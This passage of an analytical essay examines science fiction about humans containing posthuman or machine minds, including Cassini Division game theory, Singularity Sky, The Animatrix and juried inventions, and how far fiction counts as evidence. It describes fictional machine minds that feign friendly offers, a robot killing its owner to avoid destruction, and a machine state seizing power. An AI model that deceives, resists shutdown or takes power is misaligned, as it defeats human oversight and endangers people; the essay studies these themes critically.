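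The forts also guard only one of two possible entrances. The wormhole leads to New Mars, a capitalist colony that has more fast minds in storage and could wake them. Ellen May Ngwethu, one of the Division's leaders, looks for a physicist who can get her through the wormhole.

By this time the Jovians, who had sunk into a kind of senility after building the wormhole, are showing signs of activity. Ellen wants to wipe them out by crashing a string of comets into Jupiter. She loses the debate over whether to bomb them or try to communicate (Yee 2003, *The Cassini Division*). The Jovians promise gifts. When they get their chance, they cheat and try to absorb everyone they can reach (Farrell 2015, *Rationalism and the True Knowledge*). The comets fall on Jupiter after all. A reader commenting under Farrell's essay wonders whether Ellen would have had to answer for her actions if her crew had returned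 home.

Allbery can think of no other novel in which unmodified humans fight a sudden explosion of machine intelligence to a standstill. He credits MacLeod with seeing that posthumans could suffer baffling collapses, which humans could exploit. The quarantine lasts about two centuries, but the Jovians are barely awake for much of that time, so its survival is weak evidence of how well it would hold against them at full strength.

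### Why waiting can look worse than war

Ellen's plan rests on more than hatred. If one side's power is growing faster, the other side's position gets worse each year it waits.

Suppose everything the two sides could fight over is worth 100 points, and each side would lose 20 points by going to war, whoever wins. Today the humans have an 80% chance of winning, so if they attack, they gain 60 points on average and the Jovians gain nothing. In ten years the humans' chance will be 10%, and fighting would leave them worse off than surrendering.

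A treaty that gave the humans 70 points and the Jovians 30 would be better for both sides than a war today, and the Jovians would gladly sign it. But in ten years they could tear it up, and the humans would have no threat left to make. If the humans see this coming, they attack now. In general, attacking pays if:

p × V − c > K

Here p is the chance of winning now, V is the value of what is at stake, and c is the losses from the war. K is what the attackers could count on if they waited, including the years of peace before the balance shifted. Promises don't raise K unless something will still enforce them once the faster side is stronger.

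Farrell notes that this is close to one of the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of why rational states go to war. MacLeod may have arrived at the idea indirectly, since he says in *Response* (2015) that the series' ideas about game theory and rational choice came mostly from popular or secondary works.

The Jovians can do the same calculation. If they expect humans to attack while humans still can, they have good reason to hide their growth or attack first. This makes it much harder for them to reassure anyone, because a neighbour that seems weak may be hiding its strength, and a Jovian who means well would make the same friendly offer today as one who is waiting to grow stronger.

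A difference in speed makes it harder to time a first strike. Most people accept that a country may strike first if an attack is about to begin. But if humans took an hour to confirm a warning and give an order, a population as fast as Hanson's ems would have six weeks to act. Humans who waited for clear evidence of an attack might be too late to stop it, while those who acted much earlier, on weaker evidence, would be more likely to be wrong.

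The same argument has failed in real life. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the mathematician John von Neumann was among those who favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it caught up. The American government did not attack, and the two countries never fought a nuclear war. But the Soviet Union's growth left both sides able to destroy each other, so each had a reason to hold back. Nothing suggests the Jovians would stop growing while humans could still hurt them.

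A faster neighbour could raise K by giving up something it can't easily take back. The Jovians might dismantle the equipment they would need to leave the planet, or let humans control how much computing they do. Verifying either would require inspectors who understood what they saw. Since humans can't safely connect a digital computer to anything near Jupiter, they would have trouble inspecting much.

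### Judging the Jovians by their ancestors

The best argument for Ellen combines the Jovians' record with the way they live. In *The free development of each is the condition of the war*, Shalizi (2015) describes two bandits who can rob caravans together or turn on each other. If they cooperate, each makes $1,000 per raid. If only one betrays the other, the betrayer makes $2,000 and the victim loses $500. If both betray each other, neither gets anything.

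Suppose loyalty earns $1,000 per raid, while betrayal earns $2,000 once and ends the partnership for good. If d is the chance of another raid after each one, loyalty is worth $1,000 ÷ (1 − d), which is more than $2,000 only if d is more than a half. Farrell argues that d is very low for the Jovians, because those who make an agreement will die or evolve into something else before any retaliation could matter to them. Humans also won't be able to retaliate once the Jovians leave Jupiter.

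The Jovians have already wrecked the Earth once. Humans may wrongly destroy a civilisation if they attack, but they may never get another chance to decide anything if they wait.

The strongest objection is that Ellen judges living minds by the conduct of earlier ones. Rapid turnover makes the minds on Jupiter hard to trust, but it also means that those alive now are many generations removed from the ones that sent the first viruses, and are innocent of what their predecessors did. The continued spread of the viruses isn't good evidence of hostility either, since an automatic transmitter could outlive its builders. Landmines likewise go on killing people decades after a war, which doesn't prove that the villagers nearby are hostile.

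Mary-Lou Smith, a delegate to the Union's Solar Council, makes a related argument. She asks Ellen why minds more powerful than humans should be worse than them, when they could as easily be better. Ellen replies, "Because good means good for us!" Smith asks who "us" is, and says that the possibility of working together makes an "us". Both women appeal to the Union's official philosophy, the true knowledge, which holds that might makes right and that people cooperate when their interests coincide. Shalizi thinks Ellen's side of the argument is much weaker, unless she really can destroy the Jovians, which would leave no power to fear or join.

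Ellen is also confident because she doesn't believe that conscious machines are people, which is a poor reason. Salon (1999) calls her a racist for it. MacLeod defended her in a Locus interview, *Morality, Mortality, Mentality* (2000). He said that morality rests on sympathy, which requires some shared emotional capacities, and that humans therefore have no obligations to non-human entities of any kind. But his argument depends on shared emotions rather than on species. Many people feel sympathy for dogs, and the first Jovians had been human, so they may have kept at least some of their emotions.

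The moral case for attacking the Jovians depends on how much their lives count. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, puts the Union's population at thirty billion and says he has no idea whether Ellen is the saviour of the human race, the biggest mass-murderer in history, or both. If there is a 50% chance that the Jovians would kill everyone, an attack saves fifteen billion humans on average. If Jovian lives count as much as human ones and there are more than fifteen billion Jovians, the attack kills more people than it saves, but Ellen avoids this calculation by giving Jovian lives no weight.

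Self-defence doesn't depend on how many people are on each side, since one person may fight off several attackers, but it applies only to people who are actually attacking. According to Salon, Ellen would use the comets if there were even a chance that the Jovians were a threat. If one such population in ten were hostile, her rule would destroy nine harmless ones for each dangerous one. MacLeod makes her right about the Jovians, but she would have done the same to neighbours whose offer was sincere.

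### Telephones from orbit

The New Republic in Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) tries to keep out advanced technology. Its founders came mostly from Eastern Europe, and many remembered the economic upheaval after the fall of communism. The winners of an early civil war destroyed the last cornucopia machine, a device that can build almost any object from a stored pattern, and held technology at roughly the level of late nineteenth-century Europe. This guaranteed everyone a fixed place in society, enforced by a secret police.

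Then the Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploads that collects information, arrives at Rochard's World, one of the Republic's outlying colonies. It drops telephones from orbit and offers anyone who picks one up whatever they ask for if they tell it something it hasn't heard before.

Burya Rubenstein, an exiled revolutionary, gives the Festival a political tract and asks for a cornucopia machine in return. Within days nobody on the planet needs to work, and the government is losing control. Local warships attack the Festival and are destroyed. Rubenstein's revolution does little better, because people who can make anything they want need neither a governor nor a revolutionary committee. Other wishes turn out badly too. The governor asks to be a boy again and have adventures, and comes to regret it.

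The ban fails because each person can break it alone. The Festival bargains directly with individuals, so watching the ports doesn't stop the trade, and almost anyone has a story to offer. A single cornucopia machine could also undo the whole policy, since it can copy other devices and presumably itself. That is evidently why the founders destroyed the only one left.

The Republic makes things worse by treating the visit as an invasion. It sends a fleet from its capital, forty light-years away, and plans to use time travel to arrive early. This could provoke the Eschaton, a superintelligence that punishes any attempt to change the past and may go as far as blowing up a star. An engineer aboard sabotages the plan, and the Festival's defences eat the fleet. The officers' instinct is to strike first, but they have no reason to, because the Festival doesn't want the Republic's territory and will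 soon leave anyway.

Rachel Mansour, an agent from Earth, says that people there spent forty years trying to persuade the Republic to loosen its controls. They had found a low, steady level of harm from free information easier to live with than total surveillance. The colonists never had the chance to learn this gradually. They go from steam-age restrictions to unlimited wishes in a few days, and the sudden change causes some of the damage.

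When the Festival leaves, the people who want the old life settle in Novy Petrograd, where surviving officers have restored imperial rule. The others go to Plotsk, where Rachel and the engineer open a small shop that offers "access to tools and ideas". The old way of life survives in one city, among people who know the alternative and have rejected it. Their choice may preserve it better than the original ban did, at least until their children become curious about life in Plotsk.

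### The embargo on Zero One

"The Second Renaissance", a two-part short film in *The Animatrix* (2003), gives the history behind the *Matrix* films. In 2090 a household robot called B1-66ER kills its owner, who had threatened it, and tells the court that it did not want to die. The court treats the robot as property and has it destroyed. Riots follow, then a worldwide purge of robots. The surviving robots set up their own state, Zero One, in the desert, so the border exists only because humans drove the machines out.

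Zero One trades with the countries that expelled its citizens. Its products are better, human industry can't compete, and the world's factories move there until stock markets crash. The United Nations discusses an embargo and a naval blockade. Zero One's ambassadors ask to join the United Nations and settle the dispute peacefully, but the human governments refuse and begin the blockade.

An embargo can slow a faster-growing economy without stopping it from overtaking its rival. Suppose Zero One began with 1% of the human economy's output and grew by 20% a year while the human economy grew by 2%. It would overtake in about 28 years. If an embargo imposed at the start halved its growth to 10%, it would overtake in about 61 years. The extra 33 years would be valuable to governments that used them to negotiate. The governments in the film wait until Zero One dominates world industry, when an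 embargo also deprives their own people of goods they depend on.

In 2148 they try a nuclear attack instead. The reasoning that might justify a first strike applies only while the declining side can still win, so by that reasoning they attack at the wrong moment. The bombs devastate Zero One but leave most of the machines working, since radiation doesn't harm them as it harms people. The machines go to war and defeat one country after another. Human leaders then darken the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, which ruins the planet for humans as well. At the surrender ceremony in New York, Zero One's representative signs the document and detonates a bomb that kills the remaining leaders. The machines keep the other humans alive as a source of energy, asleep in a shared simulation.

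The film presents these events as a record from the machines' archives, so the winners are telling the story and have reason to dwell on the purge and the rejected ambassadors. Zero One's request for membership was still sensible. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems legal rights applies a similar idea to individuals. Zero One would still have grown as a member, and it might later have broken its promises. But the humans would have begun with treaties and trade that the machines also valued, whereas the refusal left Zero One with nothing to lose by fighting back.

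### Juries for inventions

*The Rapture of the Nerds*, a 2012 comic novel by Stross and Cory Doctorow, depicts a selective border. Most posthumans have left Earth for a cloud of computers that fills much of the Solar System. They sometimes send back designs for new technologies, some of which could wreck an industry or a whole culture. Juries of randomly chosen ordinary people decide which inventions to allow.

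Since only information crosses this border, humans can examine a design before anyone builds it. Because they can also accept what they like, the policy is easier to live with than the New Republic's ban. In the opening scene, Huw, a Welshman who dislikes technology, wakes in a friend's bathtub after a party. The friend's house rearranges its rooms according to a subscription, and the kitchen has moved to the ground floor. Many inventions are clearly already part of daily life on this Earth. Huw also finds a biohazard symbol on his forehead that he doesn't remember getting.

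Lay jurors can judge whether they want to live with an invention, but they are much less able to find out what it does, particularly if its designers are cleverer than they are and want it approved. Regulators handle a milder version of this problem today. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence that it was safe. She didn't need to be a better chemist than the manufacturer, because she could withhold approval until it answered her. A jury could do the same with a design from the cloud, if it were allowed to answer "not yet" and somebody could test the design safely.

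Even a very good jury will eventually let something through. If 50 dangerous designs arrive and the jury has a 99% chance of catching each one, there is about a 39% chance that at least one gets past. That risk would be tolerable for a faulty appliance, but not for something that can copy itself. The jury also decides only what is legal. The cloud broadcasts its designs, so anyone with a receiver and a workshop can still build one the jury rejected.

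The jury arrangement depends on the posthumans being content to send inventions and see what happens. The jury rules only on single inventions. When Huw is later uploaded to the cloud, the dispute there is over the fate of the Earth, which the jury has no power to decide.

### Which closures hold for a time

| Work | What crosses the border | Control | Where it fails | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
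| *The Cassini Division* | Viruses and probes | Orbital forts, mechanical computers | A second entrance, and trust in an offer | About two centuries |
| *Singularity Sky* | Technology | A ban, enforced by police | Visitors bargain with each person directly | At least forty years, then a few days |
| "The Second Renaissance" | Manufactured goods | Embargo and blockade | It begins after the machines have won the market | Until the war of 2148 |
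| *The Rapture of the Nerds* | Designs | Random juries | Cleverer senders, and people who ignore the verdict | While the senders leave the Earth itself alone |

Stross treats the New Republic's ban as doomed from the moment somebody outside offers an alternative, and "The Second Renaissance" treats the embargo the same way. In both cases, a government tries to deny its own people goods they want from the other side. The quarantine and the juries work for a time. Hardly anyone in the Solar Union wants a Jovian virus, so the Division has few smugglers to catch, and people can legally get most of what they want through the juries.

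None of the four removes the difference in growth, so each depends on something else happening before the difference becomes too large. The refugees in *Accelerando* use their time to leave. The Solar Union keeps its forts manned for generations. Farrell thinks any utopia will need a force like the Cassini Division, but that this one is safe only because its members are willing to die for the Union and don't use their weapons to rule it. They could aim a string of comets at the Earth as easily as at Jupiter, so anyone maintaining a long quarantine would have to keep finding people who would never consider attacking the Earth.

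## How much can an invented society tell us about a possible one?

Ken MacLeod chose to have the Jovians betray the humans in *The Cassini Division*. He could have written much the same novel with sincere Jovians and made Ellen a mass murderer, so the betrayal is little evidence of how real posthumans would behave. But the novel's reasoning about a neighbour whose power is growing faster would be just as good with that ending. An invented society can contain both events that depend on the author's choice and reasoning that doesn't, and the reader has to tell them apart.

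### Stories as thought experiments

A thought experiment tests an idea by describing an imaginary case. Some philosophers think fiction does the same job at greater length. Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, quotes Catherine Elgin's view that "works of fiction are thought experiments" and can improve our understanding of the world as other thought experiments do. On Elgin's account, a story works rather like a tailor's swatch, which shows the colour and weave of a cloth but not the size of the suit. A story can likewise show one feature of the world accurately while getting many others wrong.

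Noël Carroll points out that many philosophical thought experiments are used to refute universal claims, and he thinks some stories can do the same. His example is *The Third Man*, in which a man learns that his friend has been selling diluted penicillin in post-war Vienna. The story offers a possible counterexample to the claim that loyalty to a friend always comes first.

Uckelman also sets out a pattern that the philosopher Sören Häggqvist found in thought experiments. T is the idea under test, C is the imaginary case, and W is something that would happen in C if T were true:

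1. C is possible.
2. If T is true, W would happen in C.
3. W would not happen in C.
4. So T is false.

Uckelman thinks this is too narrow to describe fiction in general, but it fits part of *Diaspora* well. Suppose neighbours who want nothing from each other need no regular contact. Then if only one side can detect a coming disaster, the other should still heed its warning. Egan has most of the fleshers ignore the warning, so the supposition looks false. Egan's writing it that way would not be enough to show that they would ignore it, but the fleshers have good reasons to doubt the messengers, and those reasons would stand even if Egan had let the warning succeed.

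Uckelman focuses mainly on what writing a story does for the writer. She argues that plotting a story is a form of argument, because each action needs a reason that fits what the writer has already established. Her example is the veil of ignorance, John Rawls's proposal that people should choose the rules of society without knowing their own place in it. A theorist can defend the proposal in general terms, but a novelist who sets a story in such a society has to decide how it affects people's families, work and language.

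Writing a story can also reveal that two principles conflict. A polis's charter could contain both "never alter a mind without permission" and "rescue people who are in danger" for centuries without trouble, but the two conflict when Orlando is dying and does not want to be uploaded. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Science Fiction as Philosophy*, gives a starker case, in which the appealing rule of saving as many lives as possible would require killing a crying baby because that is the only way to save five people in a hideout. He calls speculative fiction with a philosophical purpose "philosophical thought experiment with blood and bones".

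Abstract schemes also leave things out. De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, report that people tend to imagine the near future in concrete detail but without much creativity, and the distant future more inventively but in less detail. They think speculative fiction can combine invention with detail. In Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War*, soldiers return from a few months of fighting to find that centuries have passed on Earth, and that food prices, medicine and even the language are strange to them. Egan's *Permutation City* gives similar detail about the lives of slow uploads. Many people could work out that a slow mind would have trouble keeping a job, but fewer would think of the novel's Slow Clubs.

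Greg Currie, another philosopher, thinks all this detail is a weakness. In *Learning from Science Fiction*, Kind (2022) explains Currie's argument that readers of a novel can't tell whether they are responding to the essential case or to the style and the characters. Kind replies with the example of Rocky, an eyeless alien in Andy Weir's *Project Hail Mary*. She says she needed the novel's fuller description to understand what sort of civilisation such a species might build.

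Both have a point. Detail helps us see how the parts of a society fit together, but it can distort our moral judgment. De Cruz, De Smedt and Schwitzgebel's *Introductory Dispute Concerning Science Fiction, Philosophy, and the Nutritional Content of Maraschino Cherries* (2020), the introduction to a story collection, cites a study in which people had to decide whether to kill one person to save several. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice a man called Chip Ellsworth III than one called Tyrone Payton, while conservatives were more willing to sacrifice Payton.

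Leaving detail out can mislead too. Fisher's *In defence of fictional examples* discusses Katherine Furman's criticism of the "ticking bomb", a case in which torturing a suspect is the only way to prevent an attack. The case stipulates that torture will work, but real victims often give false information to make the pain stop.

### Why stories are bad at probabilities

The best-known attack on reasoning from fiction is Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, kept meeting people who answered his arguments with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He objects that a story can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give a 30% chance that a weapon is a titanium sword and a 20% chance that it's a crowbar, but a novelist has to choose one weapon for the hero.

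Each extra detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. A story that settles twenty independent yes-or-no questions about the future, each as uncertain as a coin toss, describes one of about a million possible futures. *Accelerando* settles far more than twenty. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped most of the work, which is finding a reason to consider that possibility before all the others.

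Plots also need trouble. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly died out and nothing replaced it. Sudden extinction may be much likelier than a war against robots that human heroes win, but it would be dull to watch. A novel in which the fleshers and citizens ignored each other for another nine centuries would also be dull. If novelists rarely write about lasting, uneventful separations, a reader who counts failures in fiction will overestimate how often separation fails.

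Yudkowsky complains that people use *The Terminator* as a historical case, as if its war had happened on another planet, even though hardly anyone believes the film is true. He once did this himself. Someone had cited a Vernor Vinge character as evidence that brain-computer interfaces would not make people much cleverer, and Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware. Yudkowsky then realised that they were arguing about a fictional character as if he were real.

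Some experimental evidence supports this worry. De Smedt and De Cruz describe a 2003 study in which readers claimed they had known a piece of information before reading it in a story, although the experimenters had made it up. Readers can also pick up beliefs by taking a story to express its author's views and trusting the author to be right, as Currie and Ichino (2017) describe in *Truth and trust in fiction*. This trust can be sensible, but a reader who rightly trusts Egan on gravitational waves may go on to trust him about how frightened people behave at a conference.

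An author can also rig an argument by giving the other side a bad case or an unappealing spokesman, as a sceptic named Johan complains in the dialogue that De Cruz and her colleagues wrote as their introduction. Egan comes close to this in *Diaspora*, where the citizens' main opponent is a diplomat with a false conspiracy theory. A flesher who calmly said that she would rather die on Earth than live as software would have been much harder to dismiss.

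Yudkowsky's final complaint, that other people's stories stop readers from using their own imagination, is less convincing. De Smedt and De Cruz cite an experiment in which people who had just read fiction were less inclined than readers of non-fiction to say they disliked questions with many possible answers. This suggests that stories can leave readers open-minded, although a change of attitude just after reading doesn't make anyone a better forecaster.

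His other objections are strong, but mostly against treating a story as evidence of what is likely. They are weaker against using a story to suggest a problem for somebody to check by other means. *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction* defends this more modest use, arguing that hypotheses are valuable even if they fall short of knowledge.

Fisher goes further and argues that a fictional example can show that something really happens, provided that real conditions constrain the invention. The philosopher Miranda Fricker used *To Kill a Mockingbird* to show how prejudice can keep a witness from being believed, and the example works because readers know that real courts treated black defendants this way. By this standard, the fleshers' distrust is a far better example than the Minds' kindness, because weak peoples have often distrusted strong ones, with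 good reason, while nobody has ever met anything like a Mind.

Uckelman defends fiction partly on the grounds that "human nature remains human nature" in an invented world, so a writer's discoveries about people carry over to the real one. This is plausible for the fleshers and Saturn's voters but doubtful for ems after centuries of selection, and it does not apply to the Vile Offspring. The four works are therefore probably better guides to how humans would treat posthumans than to how posthumans would treat humans.

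### Does Hanson's method avoid the problem?

Hanson chose to write non-fiction partly to avoid these distortions. Yudkowsky's essay cites Hanson's 2006 blog post on the biases of science fiction. *The Age of Em* has no plot that requires a hero to survive or a war to break out. Hanson includes a feature because standard theory makes it seem the most likely result of earlier features, even if a story would have no use for it, as with the cooling pipes he describes for several pages.

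The difficulty is that plausible steps multiply. If a conclusion needs n independent steps, and each has a probability p of being right, then:

chance that the conclusion is right = pⁿ

If a scenario depends on ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. With 31 steps, the chance is just under one in a thousand, which is still higher than the odds Hanson gives his own full scenario.

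However, many of his claims don't depend on each other. Cheap copying, for example, would push wages down whether ems ran at ten times human speed or a thousand. Suppose twenty of his claims rest on the main assumption, that brain emulation comes first, and each also needs one further step of its own with an 80% chance of being right. If the main assumption holds, the chance that all twenty claims are right is only about 1%, but on average sixteen will be. So a book like this can be right in most of its claims even though it almost certainly gets some wrong.

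The forecast for biological humans depends on four conditions. Humans have to own enough when the em era begins, the ems have to respect that ownership, the cities have to avoid a ruinous war, and whatever follows the ems has to leave humans alone. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 41%. These figures are only illustrative, and they apply only if emulation comes first. That looks less likely than it did in 2016, because other kinds of AI have since advanced quickly.

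So the complaint about plots doesn't apply to Hanson, but the complaint about details partly does. He can at least state his odds, and a reader who disagrees with one step can change it and see how much of the rest still follows.

### Removing a premise

Readers can do something similar with a novel by identifying the premise its ending depends on, removing it, and asking what changes. Any problem that remains reveals something about the arrangement, while the author merely stipulated any outcome that disappears with the premise.

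In *Diaspora*, a gamma-ray burst kills the fleshers in 2996, and nothing else in the early chapters suggests that they are about to die out. Egan stipulates the burst, and with it their extinction and the four days' notice. But the warning problem doesn't depend on the burst. Any sudden danger that only the citizens could detect would raise it, including an engineered plague or a failure in the polises' own machinery.

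In *The Age of Em*, humans' income depends on the premise that ems respect property. If the ems stopped doing so, humans would lose that income within days or weeks. The ems' hot cities, low wages and standard speeds would hardly change, because few of Hanson's conclusions about ems depend on what happens to humans. Hanson shows that a population could lose all its jobs and still grow richer, so that its survival would depend on ownership alone. He argues that ownership would be secure, but he doesn't show it.

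The happy part of *Accelerando*'s ending depends on humans having an escape route and on posthumans burning out or staying at home. Without the lobsters' ship and the routers, everyone would still be at Saturn when the Vile Offspring came for it. If the Vile Offspring could thrive away from the Sun, they could follow the refugees to the brown dwarfs. If the two premises were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the happy part of the ending would have a 25% chance. Humans lose the inner planets for other reasons, because posthumans value raw matter and run an economy humans can't join. Those reasons would worry a reader even if the novel had no routers in it.

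The Culture depends on the goodwill of the Minds. Without that goodwill, almost nothing about the society, including the humans' votes, would mean much. Banks gives reasons why the Minds might be kind, but he does not base their kindness on anything the reader can check. So the Culture is very weak evidence that humans would be safe under machine rule.

The Culture novels are better evidence of what would still be wrong if humans were safe among posthumans than of whether they would be safe. Banks gives the Culture nearly every advantage, but its people still can't check what the Minds tell them and worry about being useless, and its well-meant interference starts the war on Chel. A problem that appears under such generous assumptions would probably be worse under realistic ones, while a happy ending is less informative because the author has assumed the best. The same holds for *Diaspora*,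 whose citizens want nothing that the fleshers have but still can't save most of them.

The test is limited because readers have to imagine how *Diaspora* would have gone without the burst, and they may imagine it badly. For example, a reader who thinks the fleshers' enclaves would have drifted into war by 3100 anyway will call their end discovered.

### What the authors claim

None of the three novelists has presented these books as forecasts. Banks told Roberts that the Culture is "the place we might hope to get to" once we have dealt with our stupidities. He doubted that humans could manage it without changing their genes, and said that if he were a betting man, he would bet with the cynics. He thought AI was inevitable, barring catastrophes, but that it was premature to debate what it would be like, even though the Culture depends on the character of its AIs.

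Stross has gone furthest in warning readers not to treat fiction as a forecast. In a 2011 blog essay, "Three arguments against the singularity", he doubted that anyone would build human-like AI, because people want machines that serve their purposes rather than machines with their own. He also expected religious conflict over uploading. In a 2023 talk, "We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus", he complained that technology billionaires were treating the science fiction of their youth as a plan. He said that science fiction writers are entertainers who write what sells, and that they have recycled old ideologies without testing them. Together, the two pieces are good grounds for ignoring the timetable of *Accelerando*, though neither refutes its economics.

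Egan's later fiction is also more cautious. In *Zendegi* (2010), set mostly in the late 2020s, researchers can make only a crude partial copy of a man's mind, and Egan satirizes a project to build a benevolent superintelligence. This suggests, if only indirectly, that he did not regard the mass uploading in *Diaspora*, which happens this century, as a forecast of when it would occur.

People still use the books in arguments about AI. The 2025 post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* treats the novel as a source of intuitions and is careful about its limits. It says that most of the technology in the first chapter could just about be built now. It also approves of Stross not pushing for a political outcome, but warns that he was biased towards a story humans could follow. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was less careful in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving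 Grace". He wrote that Gurgeh's victory in *The Player of Games* shows the Culture's values to be a winning strategy even in a game designed by a ruthless society. But Banks chose to have Gurgeh win, so the victory is not evidence that those values would win in reality. Amodei also argues that values such as fairness and cooperation tend to draw people onto the same side, which readers can assess without relying on the novel.
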